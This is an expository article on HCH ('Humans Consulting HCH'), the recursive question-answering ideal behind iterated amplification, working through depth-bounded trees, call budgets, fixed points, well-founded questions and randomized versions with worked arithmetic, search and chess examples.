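# Depth-bounded HCH and whether the unbounded HCH tree is well defined

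## What HCH is and why its definition needs care

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering questions. A person gets a question and, while working on it, may put further questions to a machine that imitates that same person perfectly. The imitated person has the machine too, and can ask it questions that further imitations answer. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) described the idea in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a blog post first published on 29 January 2016 and reposted on 25 November 2018. Nobody can build HCH. It is a theoretical target that describes what a person would conclude with far more thinking than one life allows, and researchers can compare methods for training AI systems with it.

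The description of HCH is circular because the machine's answers depend on what the person would answer with the machine's help, which in turn depends on the machine's answers. Circularity of this kind is common in mathematics and can be harmless. The equation x = x/2 + 1 has x on both sides, and exactly one number, 2, satisfies it. But every number satisfies x = x, and no number satisfies x = x + 1. Working out how many solutions such an equation has can take much longer than writing it down. Similarly, anyone who uses HCH has to find out whether its description fits one question-answerer, several, or none.

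### Hugh and his machine

Christiano calls the person Hugh. The machine answers a question Q by "perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer question Q", where the imitated Hugh can also use the machine. Suppose someone asks Hugh how long a flight will take, and he asks the machine whether there will be a headwind. The machine returns exactly what Hugh would have written if someone had asked him about the headwind directly and he could use the machine. That Hugh might have asked the machine about air pressure over the Atlantic, which could have led to further questions in the same way. Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, describes an infinite tree of humans in boxes, who split questions up, pass the parts to other humans in boxes and get the replies instantly.

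An earlier version of the post, *Humans consulting HCH*, defines HCH slightly differently. It starts with a human whose machine imitates her, then gives the imitated human a machine of her own, and ends with an ellipsis. This wording adds one machine at a time, which suggests a tree built downwards. The later wording describes a single machine in terms of itself, which suggests an equation to be solved. It takes some work to determine when the two definitions are equivalent.

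Christiano offers HCH as the best way he had to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he grants that it has plenty of problems. Zhu interprets this judgment as what a person would think about a topic after thinking for arbitrarily long. No copy of Hugh needs to live that long, because each copy can make some progress, write it into a question and pass it to the next copy, who continues from there. Zhu argues that if a series of copies can stand in for one person thinking for a long time, it can also stand in for teams of such people, and for teams of teams, up to the intellectual output of an economy the size of the United States.

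HCH is also the ideal behind iterated amplification, a training method proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A human answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, the model learns to predict the team's answers, and copies of the improved model help the human in the next round. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human, though its inner workings will generally look nothing like such a team. In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* still listed the method among those that researchers had proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

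Because HCH itself cannot be run, Christiano also defines versions that can. For a prediction algorithm P, he defines HCH^P as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P. He also defines a reinforcement learning version, in which an algorithm maximises the rating it gets from a human who has consulted that same system, and a version for a prediction market. He warns against confusing HCH^P with P's prediction of HCH. For HCH^P, P predicts what a human would say after consulting P's own, possibly poor, answers. To predict HCH, P must predict what the ideal would say, which would generally give better predictions but is harder to implement. All of the runnable versions are defined in terms of themselves, so they are still circular.

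Zhu calls the arrangement with Hugh weak HCH, in which copies communicate only by asking and answering questions. In strong HCH, they can also talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory. Zhu reports that most people use "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. Here "HCH" always means the weak version, as in Christiano's original text.

### Where the idea came from

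Christiano had worked on related definitions for years before the name HCH existed. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (April 2012), he tried to make precise what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a goal by pointing to a process that would work out the right goal. He did not consider the result an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

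Christiano's proposal of 21 December 2014, approval-directed bootstrapping, already contains the recursion. An AI agent called Arthur takes the actions that his overseer, again called Hugh, would rate highly. Because the overseer should be very smart, Christiano proposed letting Hugh consult Arthur while rating Arthur's actions. This second Arthur is also overseen by Hugh, who can again consult Arthur. Christiano wrote that, in principle, this defines "the entire infinite regress" before Arthur has done anything. A reply in the discussion thread *Recent AI safety work* describes the limiting case, with unlimited computing power, as an emulated person who can create copies of himself and see their outputs immediately, where the copies can delegate further. This description fits HCH almost exactly.

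Most of the mathematics is in *Implementing our considered judgment*, an undated essay from the series *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Here Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question with all his normal tools plus an oracle, which replies to any other question with his considered judgment about it. His considered judgment is whatever he would have written at the end of the same process, had it started from that other question. He calls the oracle J and his own answers, given J, the improved version R^J. If J and R^J are the same, further reflection leaves his views unchanged and he has reached what he calls a reflective equilibrium. (At least one J like this exists if J may answer at random, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem.)

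The essay also describes a way to approximate J. A powerful predictor answers 99% of the time by guessing what Christiano would have said. The other 1% of the time, Christiano answers the question himself with the predictor's help, and his answer goes into the log the predictor works from. If the predictor never errs, each of its answers is the one Christiano would give with its help, which is the definition of considered judgment.

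By January 2016, then, Christiano was mostly naming something he had already discussed in many variants. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the recursive acronym.

### Notation and assumptions

Let there be a set of questions and a set of answers. A question-answerer J is a function that takes any question to an answer. Write H(q, J) for the answer that the human gives to question q when J answers his sub-questions. Every J then gives rise to a new question-answerer F(J), namely the human with J at his disposal:

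F(J)(q) = H(q, J) for every question q.

F is the consultation map, and F(J) is what Christiano writes as R^J. To see it at work, take just two questions. Asked whether there is a headwind, Hugh reads the forecast and writes "yes" without touching the machine. Asked how long the flight will take, he puts the headwind question to the machine and writes "8 hours" if the reply is "yes" and "7 hours" otherwise. Start with a useless machine J that answers "no" to everything, and apply F repeatedly:

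| Question-answerer | Is there a headwind? | How long is the flight? |
|---|---|---|
| J | no | no |
| F(J) | yes | 7 hours |
| F(F(J)) | yes | 8 hours |
| F(F(F(J))) | yes | 8 hours |

After one round, Hugh's estimate of the wind is correct, but his estimate of the flight time still depends on the bad machine. After two rounds, neither estimate depends on it, and further rounds don't change them.

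For H(q, J) to mean anything, some things have to stay fixed. *Implementing our considered judgment* holds the human and his surroundings constant, so that every consultation is "the same two days unfolding over and over again" with a different question and a different J. The copies do not age, remember one another or learn from earlier calls, and the same q and J always lead to the same answer. (If Hugh tosses coins, or J answers at random, H(q, J) is a probability distribution over answers instead.)

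The number of possible questions and answers is also finite, because Christiano represents each one as a computer file of at most one gigabyte. The number of possible files has about 2.4 billion digits. Hugh can also make only finitely many calls to J in his few days. The whole tree may still be infinite, because even if each copy asks only three questions, the chain of copies below him may go on forever.

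The last assumption is that J replies at once. Without it, Hugh would spend his two days waiting for a copy who was himself waiting for a copy. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth describes the equivalent trick of freezing time for each human until the part of the tree below him has finished. If that part never finishes, the human stays frozen and never answers, so assuming that J replies at once also assumes that there is a reply.

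### How does the recursion bottom out?

"HCH is easy to specify very precisely," Christiano writes. Among the comments under the repost is one from Richard Kennaway, who did not see how it works at all and asked how the recursion bottoms out. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh must do so too, and so must the imitation that this one consults. If the real Hugh does not ask, the machine sits unused. And supposing that the chain does stop somewhere, at the nth copy, what is different about that copy, and does he know that he is the nth? (Kennaway also doubted that the arrangement gains anything over Hugh answering alone.)

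H takes two inputs, a question and a question-answerer J, and neither specifies a copy's place in the tree. As Kennaway says, two copies with the same question and the same J do the same thing. So if one copy stops where another went on, he must have a different question or a different J. Hugh can make the questions differ himself by only asking questions that are easier than the one he got. Making J differ requires an outside rule that gives some copies a different J or none.

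Christiano's claim still holds, but it establishes less than it seems to. His description of Hugh amounts to the equation J(q) = H(q, J) for every question q, or J = F(J) for short. This condition on J is precise once H is fixed, but it leaves open how many question-answerers satisfy it. Suppose Hugh always passes a certain question to the machine unchanged and copies out the answer. For that question H(q, J) is just J(q), so the equation reads J(q) = J(q), and any answer satisfies it. Christiano conceded the general point when another commenter, cousin_it, suggested that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. He replied that if the questions are not well-founded, HCH "isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H". A question is well-founded when its call tree, the tree of sub-questions it sets off, contains no endless chain.

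There are three ways to make HCH precise. The first is to cut the tree off at a fixed depth. Let HCH_0 be the human working alone and let HCH_(n+1)(q) = H(q, HCH_n). Then HCH_n is HCH with depth n, and the copies at the bottom stop because they have no machine to consult. The second is to let n grow and take the answer HCH_n approaches, if there is one; call this the depth limit. Harth defines the version with a learned predictor this way, as a limit over successive rounds of training, and notes that no one could carry out infinitely many rounds. The third drops the tree and requires only consistency, so HCH is any J that consultation leaves unchanged. Such a J satisfies J = F(J), which makes it a fixed point of F. Considered judgment in Christiano's essay is a fixed point in this sense.

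Writers often switch between these definitions. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M, which is the consultation map under another name. Repeatedly training a model to imitate Amp(M), he writes, "limits to the fixed point of the Amp operator", and this fixed point is HCH, "effectively a massive tree of humans". His description thus includes a limit, a fixed point and a tree, and a footnote adds that reaching HCH would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The differences don't affect the answer to the flight question, because every tree at least one consultation deep gives eight hours, so the limit is eight hours, and so is the only fixed point.

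## HCH with depth n: the recursive definition and its cost

Cutting the tree off at a fixed depth removes the circularity from HCH. HCH_0 is the human working alone, and each further level builds on the one below:

HCH_(n+1)(q) = H(q, HCH_n)

HCH still appears on both sides of the definition, but the HCH on the right is one level shallower. Computing HCH_3 requires HCH_2, which requires HCH_1, which requires HCH_0, and Hugh needs no machine for HCH_0.

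For every n there is exactly one HCH_n, by induction on n. Hugh alone gives one answer to each question, so there is exactly one HCH_0. Now suppose there is exactly one HCH_n. H yields one answer for each pair of a question and a question-answerer, so H(q, HCH_n) is a single answer for every q, and these answers make up HCH_(n+1). HCH_n is therefore the result of applying the consultation map F to HCH_0 n times. If Hugh tosses coins, the same proof works with probability distributions in place of answers.

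This proof holds whatever Hugh asks, even if his questions are unhelpful. If he passes a question q on unchanged, consistency alone allows any answer. With depth n, however, HCH_n(q) equals HCH_(n-1)(q), and so on down to HCH_0(q), so the lowest Hugh answers with nobody left to ask and the others relay his answer. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, describes the unlimited version as an infinite tower "that never does any work". For this question, Kennaway was right to doubt that the arrangement gains anything.

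### What the lowest humans get

The definition has to specify what happens when the lowest Hugh, who is used to asking the machine, tries to consult it. He might have no machine, a machine that stays silent, or one that gives a default reply such as "I don't know" to every question. Each choice gives its own HCH_0 and, because every level builds on the one below, possibly its own HCH_n for every n. The induction shows that HCH_n is unique once this choice is fixed.

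Let Z be a machine that gives the same default reply to every question. Then F(Z) is Hugh with access to Z, and it takes the place of HCH_0. F(Z) matches Hugh working alone only if Z doesn't distract him. It could do worse, since he might well spend half his day asking Z questions.

Kennaway asked whether the nth copy knows that he is the nth. That depends on what he has in place of a working machine. A Hugh with no machine can see that he is at the bottom, and a Hugh with a silent machine finds out after his first question. A Hugh whose machine gives a default reply may never find out if the reply looks like a real answer. The Hugh one level up has a working machine in every case, so he can't tell how close he is to the bottom unless somebody tells him.

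Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by a research organisation that studied how to divide difficult thinking among many people, includes a scheme in which the humans do get this information. They work on one task in sequence, and each sees the previous person's draft and the number of calls remaining. For three calls the formula is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

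which is easiest to read from the inside. The first human sees the task x, the number 2 and a placeholder instead of a draft. The last sees the number 0 and knows that nobody will revise his work.

Telling each human in the tree his level gives H a third input, so that HCH_(n+1)(q) = H(q, n+1, HCH_n). The induction still works. But a Hugh with two levels below him may now behave differently from a Hugh with nine, so each level has its own consultation map, and there is no longer a single F whose fixed points can be compared with the tree. HCH_n, as defined here, therefore doesn't give the humans their level as an input, though Hugh can write a number into the questions he asks.

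Ought's *Recursive amplification*, a programming tutorial, implements the definition in a few dozen lines of code, with a language model in Hugh's place. At any depth above 0, the model first writes sub-questions, the program answers each of them at one depth lower, and the answers go above the original question as background. At depth 0, the model answers the question without writing sub-questions, since there is no lower level to answer them. The prompt doesn't state the depth. Its instruction is worded the same at every level, and mentions "the background information above" even at depth 0, where there is none.

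### A multiplication at three depths

Ought illustrates recursion with a human who has fifteen minutes to answer "What is 351 × 5019?" She splits 351 into 300 + 50 + 1 and asks three sub-questions, each answered by a separate human. She first asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. Finally, she asks for the sum of those two results and 5,019, and gives the reply, 1,761,669, as her answer.

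Most people could do all this with a pencil in fifteen minutes, so to make the depth matter, suppose Hugh is weaker at arithmetic. He can multiply by a number with a single non-zero digit, such as 300 or 2, and he can add a short column. He splits up anything harder if he has a machine, and rounds if he doesn't. At depth 0 he has no machine, so he rounds the problem to 350 × 5,000 and writes 1,750,000. At depth 1 he asks the three sub-questions, which a Hugh without a machine can answer, and the result is exact. Depth 2 gives the same result, because the Hughs who answer the sub-questions now have machines but don't need to use them.

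Suppose the lowest Hugh, at depth 0, has a machine that replies "0" to everything, and he doesn't know this. He asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 0, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 0. He then asks for 0 + 0 + 5019, gets 0 again, and writes that down. A more watchful Hugh would have noticed, but this one trusts his machine, as he has good reason to do everywhere else in the tree. He could have produced a decent estimate himself, but he didn't try because he expected the machine to do better.

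At depth 1 the useless machine does no harm, since the lowest Hughs get only easy questions and leave it alone. The trouble comes back with a slightly longer question, "What is twice 351 × 5019?", for which Hugh asks the machine for the product and doubles the reply himself:

| Depth | 351 × 5019, no machine at the bottom | 351 × 5019, "0" machine at the bottom | Twice 351 × 5019, no machine at the bottom | Twice 351 × 5019, "0" machine at the bottom |
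|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,750,000 | 0 | 3,500,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,761,669 | 1,761,669 | 3,500,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,761,669 | 1,761,669 | 3,523,338 | 3,523,338 |

For the longer question at depth 1, the error is less than one per cent if Hugh knows he is on his own, but the answer is useless if he doesn't. At depth 2 the difference disappears. The choice of bottom answers matters here only when questions that Hugh would rather split reach the bottom.

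"I don't know" would be a better default than "0", because the Hugh who receives it can tell it apart from a real result and fall back on rounding. Vaniver suggests that the copies could also send such messages up the tree when they can't make progress on a sub-question.

### How many humans the tree needs

If every human above the bottom asks b questions, the tree has one human at the top, b below him, b² below them, and b^n at the bottom. The total for HCH_n is

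1 + b + b² + … + b^n = (b^(n+1) − 1)/(b − 1) for b greater than 1,

and n + 1 when b is 1. If some humans ask fewer than b questions, this is an upper limit. The multiplication at depth 1 has b = 3, and so four humans.

In 2018 the commenter cousin_it asked Christiano about a larger case, with ten levels of humans who each have one day to think and can ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that this might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, but said it was hard to know. Ten levels of humans means nine levels of sub-questions, so this is HCH_9, which takes 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million person-years. If "ten levels" instead meant ten levels of sub-questions below the top human, this would be HCH_10, which takes 11,111,111,111 person-days, or about thirty million person-years. Writers count in both ways, and the choice changes the total time here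 about tenfold. Ought's tutorial counts levels of sub-questions, as the notation HCH_n does.

A billion of those 1.11 billion humans, or 90%, are at the bottom. When each human asks b questions, the share is about (b − 1)/b, which is already half for b = 2. The rule for what the lowest humans get therefore determines how most of the work in a full tree is done.

If each human asks his ten questions at once and the copies work in parallel, the answer arrives after ten days, one for each level. If each human waits for one reply before asking the next question, only one person works at a time, and the answer takes 1,111,111,111 days. Ought's tutorial code asks in parallel for speed, but this means later questions can't draw on earlier replies. In the multiplication example, the third question contains the replies to the first two, so a Hugh who had to ask everything at once would have to do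 the addition himself.

HCH avoids the waiting by assuming that replies arrive instantly. For a version with real people, Ought considers stopping each person's clock while they wait, but this gives them extra time to think and so breaks the fifteen-minute limit. Each person could instead write a simple program that combines the replies, but this restricts how they can use the replies. Ought prefers to bring in a new worker after every reply, who continues from the previous worker's notes. The top job in the multiplication then takes four workers, one to ask each of the three questions and one to finish, and the whole tree takes seven workers instead of four.

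Many of the calls the formula counts may be repeats. Vaniver points out that a tree searching for a mathematical proof could prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. Ought's remedy is to save every reply and reuse it when the same question recurs. In HCH_n, each reply must be stored with its level as well as its question, because HCH_2 and HCH_5 may answer the same question differently.

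A large tree isn't necessarily a wasteful one. *AI safety via debate* (2018) discusses the choice of the best holiday destination from a list, for a human who can compare two places at a time. An amplification tree for this problem needs a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of places. Hugh splits the list into halves, asks for the best place in each half and compares the two replies. HCH_0 can handle two places, HCH_1 four, and HCH_n 2^(n+1). A list of 1,024 places therefore takes depth 9 and 1,023 humans, which is also the number of matches in a knockout tournament with 1,024 players. Each further level roughly doubles the number of humans, but it also doubles the length of the list. (In debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, a depth of two is enough for any length of list.)

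### A budget of calls instead of a depth

Ought proposes limiting the total number of calls and leaving the depth open. In its notation, f(x, n) is the solution to task x with at most n calls to the human. Each human in the tree has a budget and decides the maximum share of it that each sub-question may use. The reply includes the amount the sub-question actually used, and only that amount is deducted from the budget. Ought credits the rule to Christiano's implementation of ALBA, an earlier proposal of his.

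Suppose Hugh gets 351 × 5019 with a budget of ten calls, his own included, and allows up to five for each sub-question:

| Step | Budget before | Allowed | Used | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh's own call | 10 | – | 1 | 9 |
| 300 × 5019 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 50 × 5019 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| The sum | 7 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Without the refund, the first sub-question would have taken five of his calls and left four. If he had allotted those four to the second, he would have had none left for the sum. The refund lets him allot calls generously before he knows how hard a sub-question is.

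This scheme, too, has exactly one result for every finite n. A human with a budget of one can make only his own call, so he answers alone and f(x, 1) is HCH_0(x). With a budget of n, his own call uses one, so each sub-question gets at most n − 1. By induction, every f(x, n) depends only on cases already settled. The proof relies on deducting that one call, because a human who could pass on his whole budget might start a chain that never ends. Hugh also has to know his budget in order to divide it, so with a budget of one he knows that he has no help.

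A call budget and a uniform depth limit produce differently shaped trees. A budget of 1,111 calls allows a full tree of depth 3 with ten questions per human, or a single chain of 1,111 humans. It also allows a tree that, after the top human's call, gives one call to each of nine easy sub-questions and the remaining 1,101 to a hard one. A uniform depth limit of 3 gives the hard sub-question the same number of levels as the easy ones. Giving it twelve levels would require raising the limit for the whole tree, which could then use up to 1,111,111,111,111 calls.

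With budgets, however, Hugh has to guess how hard each sub-question is before anyone has worked on it, and if he allows too little, he uses up that budget on a poor reply. Refunds also favour asking questions one at a time, because a Hugh who asks ten at once must divide his budget before any of it comes back. And two copies with the same question can give different answers because one had a larger budget, whereas in HCH_n the answer depends only on the question and the level.

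Ought calls the case of unbounded n HCH, but it wants systems that people can build. Ideally, these would come with a guarantee that, for any task and any "achievable" quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough. Ought defines f for finite n because the guarantee makes no sense without that definition. The definition doesn't provide the guarantee, though, because whether more calls lead to better answers depends on how well Hugh splits his questions. If he passes his question on unchanged, he and his copies use up any budget relaying it, and the last copy answers as if he had been alone from the start. Ought presents the guarantee as a goal.

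### Depth in a trained system

Since nobody can hire a billion copies of Hugh, the practical proposals replace the copies with a trained predictor. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth gives a recursion for this case that parallels HCH_n. HCH^P_0 is what the prediction algorithm P learns when trained to predict the human's own answers. Harth then defines HCH^P_n as what P learns when trained to predict HCH^P_(n-1), but this would only copy the level below. For each round of training to add a level, P has to predict what the human says after consulting HCH^P_(n-1), which is consistent with Christiano's definition of HCH^P. This is the same step as training a model to imitate Amp(M) in Hubinger's account.

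Every level needs its own training run, so depth n takes n + 1 runs. If each human asks two questions, HCH_99 contains about 1.27 × 10^30 humans, but the recursion would reach that depth in 100 runs. In each run, humans would only have to supply enough examples for P to learn from. The result matches HCH_n exactly only if every run succeeds perfectly. If HCH^P_3 makes mistakes, the human gets those mistakes as answers while P is learning level 4.

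A system trained by amplification does not always have a depth equal to the number of training rounds. Liam Donovan asked in a forum thread on recursive approaches to AI alignment whether one could always describe an amplification procedure as an "n-depth approximation of HCH at step x". His impression was that, with an arbitrarily capable learning system, the agent at step x would be exactly as capable as an HCH tree of depth x, even if nothing inside it looked like a tree. The reply was that this depends on the amplification procedure. If the human may ask one assistant one question, the result approximates a chain of humans, which has a depth but doesn't branch. If the procedure improves the agent by giving it more and more facts, there are no sub-questions, and "depth" has no meaning.

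Let M_x be the model after x rounds of the standard procedure. Donovan's impression is correct if M_0 answers exactly as Hugh does alone and each round of training reproduces F perfectly, because then M_x = HCH_x by the same induction as before. The condition on M_0 is easy to overlook, and it fails if training starts from an untrained network. M_x is then a tree with x layers of humans, the lowest of whom consult that network. If the network answered "0" to everything, then after two rounds the model would still answer 0 when asked for twice 351 × 5019, whereas a model that started as Hugh would answer correctly.

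## When the unbounded tree ends by itself

Without a depth limit, whether the tree ends depends on what Hugh does with each question. If he passes every question on unchanged, each copy waits for the copy below him and nobody ever starts on an answer. This infinite regress can also happen when the questions differ. If Hugh is asked whether 7 is a lucky number, he might decide that it is lucky if 8 is, and ask a copy about 8. That copy would then ask about 9, and so on without end.

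The flight question causes no regress. Its tree ends without a depth bound, so every deep enough cut-off tree, the limit as depth grows, and the fixed point all give the same answer.

### Ways of working that avoid the regress

In reply to Kennaway, Vaniver suggested a simple policy: Hugh answers whatever he can, splits anything too complicated into sub-questions, and combines the replies. For example, if Hugh can't prove a mathematical conjecture but could if he had lemmas A, B and C, he asks for each lemma separately. The copy who gets A wants lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac, and the copy who gets Aa sees how to prove it and writes down the proof. The copy working on A then looks through the returned proofs, disproofs and undecided cases, and either writes his conclusion about A or asks something else.

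Vaniver thought this would probably terminate if answers can return up the tree. That is a demanding condition, because the policy doesn't require Aa to be easier than A. A Hugh who always wants one more lemma, each as hard as the last, splits every question and never finishes. The lemmas may also be circular, with A needing B, B needing C and C needing A.

Vaniver therefore proposed that Hugh write extra information into his questions, such as a number showing how far the original question has been divided, or the whole chain of questions so far. A copy who receives A and finds A further up the chain knows that there's no point in asking for B again. He can guess, or report that he's stuck so that the copy above can try another route. But he has to recognise A even when it's worded differently, as with "Should we hire Anna?" and "Is Anna the right person for the job?" The chain also gets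 longer at every level, so with Christiano's one-gigabyte files it would eventually leave no room for the question.

Reports of failure can't end a regress on their own, since a copy has to stop before he can report anything.

### A falling counter

The number Vaniver mentions can do everything that an outside depth limit does. Suppose every question q comes with a whole number k. If k is 0, Hugh answers q alone, without using the machine. If k is greater than 0, he works on q in his usual way but attaches k − 1 to every question he asks.

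Let J be any fixed point for a Hugh who follows this rule, with no cut-off anywhere. Writing H for his usual way of working, we get

J(q, 0) = HCH_0(q)

J(q, k+1) = H(q, HCH_k) = HCH_(k+1)(q)

The first line is the rule for 0. For the second, suppose J answers questions marked k as HCH_k does. A Hugh with a question marked k + 1 then gets the same replies he would get in HCH_(k+1), so he writes the same answer. By induction, unbounded HCH answers the question (q, n) with HCH_n(q).

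The equivalence holds only if Hugh follows the rule. If he writes a higher number whenever a question looks hard, every copy of him that gets that question will do the same, and the chain may never reach 0. He must also ignore the number until it reaches 0. If he splits questions more coarsely when k is low, he may be acting sensibly, but he no longer reproduces HCH_n, because the humans in HCH_n don't know their level.

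*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post on which problems HCH could solve in principle, uses a counter of this kind. Hugh has to find out whether a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, will accept a given input. He can ask for the machine's state and the symbol in front of it after i steps. To answer, a copy asks three questions about step i − 1: what the state and current symbol were, what symbol was to the left, and what symbol was to the right. Copies answer questions about step 0 directly, since they know how the machine starts. The top Hugh calculates a number of steps by which the machine must have finished and asks about that step. Even an enormous number can fit into a short question, since 10^30 takes only thirty-one digits to write.

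### Well-founded questions

The call tree of q comes from the following process. Hugh starts work on q. Whenever he asks a sub-question, he is frozen until the reply arrives, and a copy of him starts work on the sub-question under the same rule. The tree consists of all the humans who start work in this process, each joined to the one who asked him. The order matters because Hugh's second sub-question may depend on the reply to his first, so if the first reply never comes, he never asks the second.

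The height of the tree is the number of consultations in its longest downward chain. If Hugh answers a question directly, its tree has height 0. The tree for 351 × 5019 has height 1, and the tree for twice that product has height 2.

A well-founded question, one whose call tree has no endless chain, has a finite call tree. This follows from Dénes König's 1927 lemma that an infinite tree contains an endless path if every point in it has finitely many branches. Hugh asks only finitely many questions in his few days, so a tree of Hughs with no endless chain must be finite. The lemma would not apply if Hugh could ask infinitely many questions. He might ask one that leads to a chain of length 1, one that leads to a chain of length 2, and so on. Every chain would end, but the chains would have no maximum length.

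We can show that a question is well-founded by giving each question in its tree a size, a whole number from 0 upwards, and checking that Hugh only asks questions smaller than the one he is answering. A chain that starts at size 12 can then have at most twelve consultations. *Well Founded Recursion*, in the manual for the proof-checking language Lean, describes the programming version, in which each recursive call must have arguments that are smaller "in a suitable sense". Kennaway reached the same condition in his exchange with Vaniver. The falling counter is one such size. Every well-founded question has a size, since the height of each question's own call tree will do, but that height may be unknown until the tree has run.

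### Why the definitions agree

The following result applies the usual induction for recursive programs to HCH. It is not a published theorem about HCH. It assumes that Hugh is deterministic and that J can influence him only through its replies to his questions. It also assumes that if Hugh wouldn't use his machine, he would give the same answer without one.

**Agreement theorem.** If the call tree of q has height h, there is one answer a such that HCH_n(q) = a for every n ≥ h, whatever the bottom answers are. Every fixed point J also has J(q) = a.

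The proof is by induction on h. If h is 0, Hugh writes his answer without asking anything. His answer doesn't depend on J, so HCH_n(q) is the same for every n, and J(q) = H(q, J) is that same answer for every fixed point J.

Now let h be at least 1, and suppose the theorem holds for all questions with trees of height less than h. Take any n ≥ h. Before he consults anyone, Hugh has seen only q, so his first sub-question is the same whichever question-answerer he has. The sub-question's tree has height at most h − 1, so by assumption HCH_(n-1) and every fixed point J give the same reply to it. Since Hugh has seen the same reply in every case, he asks the same second sub-question and again gets the same reply. This continues until he has no more questions, and he then writes the same answer in every case. Therefore HCH_n(q) = H(q, HCH_(n-1)) = H(q, J) = J(q).

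The depth limit therefore exists for q, and HCH_n reaches it at depth h or earlier. The tree for twice 351 × 5019 has height 2, which is why the machine that replied "0" to everything stopped affecting the answer at depth 2.

If all of Hugh's possible questions are well-founded, their answers together form the only fixed point. If only some are, the theorem still gives each of those a unique answer. A regress about lucky numbers doesn't affect Hugh's answer about the flight time, because he never asks about lucky numbers when he estimates a flight. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct. If Hugh thinks that 300 × 5019 is 1,500,000, for example, his answer to 351 × 5019 will be unique but wrong.

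### When Hugh behaves randomly

If Hugh tosses coins, the same question can produce a small tree on one occasion and a large one on another, so there may be no single height that covers every case. Let p_n be the probability that the call tree of q is taller than n. If the full tree ends with probability 1, the result becomes a bound on the error. For any set of answers, the probability that HCH_n gives an answer in the set differs from the probability that the full tree does by at most p_n.

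To see why, we can fix in advance the coin tosses for every place in the tree, such as "the copy who gets the second sub-question of the first sub-question", and run HCH_n and the full tree with the same tosses. Every Hugh is then deterministic, though copies in different places may behave differently. If the full tree has height at most n, no copy at the bottom of HCH_n tries to consult anyone, so both trees give the same answer. They can differ only when the full tree is taller than n, which happens with probability p_n.

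As n grows, p_n falls towards the probability that the tree never ends. If that probability is 0, the distribution of HCH_n's answers approaches that of the full tree, whatever answers are used at the bottom.

It also has only one consistent answer distribution. Suppose J is a randomised fixed point, meaning that it draws a fresh answer at each call and its answer to any question q has the same distribution as the answer of a Hugh who consults J. The replies that Hugh gets then have the same distributions as the answers of other Hughs who consult J. Unrolling J n times gives a tree of depth n whose lowest humans consult J. By the argument with the coins, this tree's answer distribution is within p_n of the full tree's. This is true for every n, so if p_n goes to 0, J has exactly the full tree's distribution.

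For example, suppose Hugh looks for Anna in the alphabetical list Anna, Ben, Clara using a randomized binary search. He picks a name at random. If it is Anna, he answers "yes". Otherwise he asks the machine whether Anna is among the names before the one he picked. With probability 1/3 he picks Anna at once. With probability 1/6 he picks Clara and his copy picks Ben, so they need a third human. The error bounds are thus 2/3 at depth 0, 1/6 at depth 1 and 0 at depth 2. If the lowest Hugh writes "no" whenever he has nobody left to ask, HCH_1 wrongly answers "no" with probability exactly 1/6, so the bound can't be improved in general.

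Olmedo, Kaminski and colleagues (2016), in *Reasoning about Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, use the same construction to define the meaning of a random recursive program. They replace each recursive call with a copy of the program, do this n times, and put a command that never returns a result at the bottom. The program's meaning is the limit as n grows. In HCH, the bottom command would correspond to a Hugh at the lowest level who freezes permanently as soon as he tries to consult. The probability of each answer then never falls as the tree gets deeper, so it always has a limit. If the limits add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that no answer ever comes.

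One of their programs stops immediately with probability 1/2 and otherwise calls itself three times. It eventually ends with probability (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%. If Hugh worked like this, p_n would stay above 38% at every depth, so the theorem couldn't rule out a large influence from the bottom answers.

### Chess, and positions that come back

*Implementing our considered judgment* uses chess to show that a fixed point can contain ordinary recursion. To answer "Does white win this game of chess?", Christiano would ask J about the position after each of white's possible moves. If white wins in any of these positions, white wins the original one, and if white loses in all of them, black wins. If the position is already checkmate, he gives the result directly. If every game ended, the question would be well-founded and its answer would be unique. The answer would also be correct, by induction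 from the checkmates, as long as no copy made a mistake.

But chess pieces can go back to where they came from. Imagine a position P1 in which every white move loses except one, a rook move that leads to P2. There every black move loses except a rook move to P3. From P3 white's only good move is to put his rook back, which gives P4, and black's only good reply is to put his own rook back, which gives P1 again. Each position is then worth exactly as much as the next:

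J(P1) = J(P2) = J(P3) = J(P4) = J(P1)

J satisfies this if it gives the same answer for all four positions, whether that answer is "white wins", "black wins" or "draw". "Draw" is correct because the game never ends, but consistency doesn't rule out the other two answers. As Christiano warns, such a cycle "could be incorrectly assigned any value". Allowing Hugh to answer "draw" doesn't solve the problem, because he also has to notice that the position has repeated, and he can't tell that from the board.

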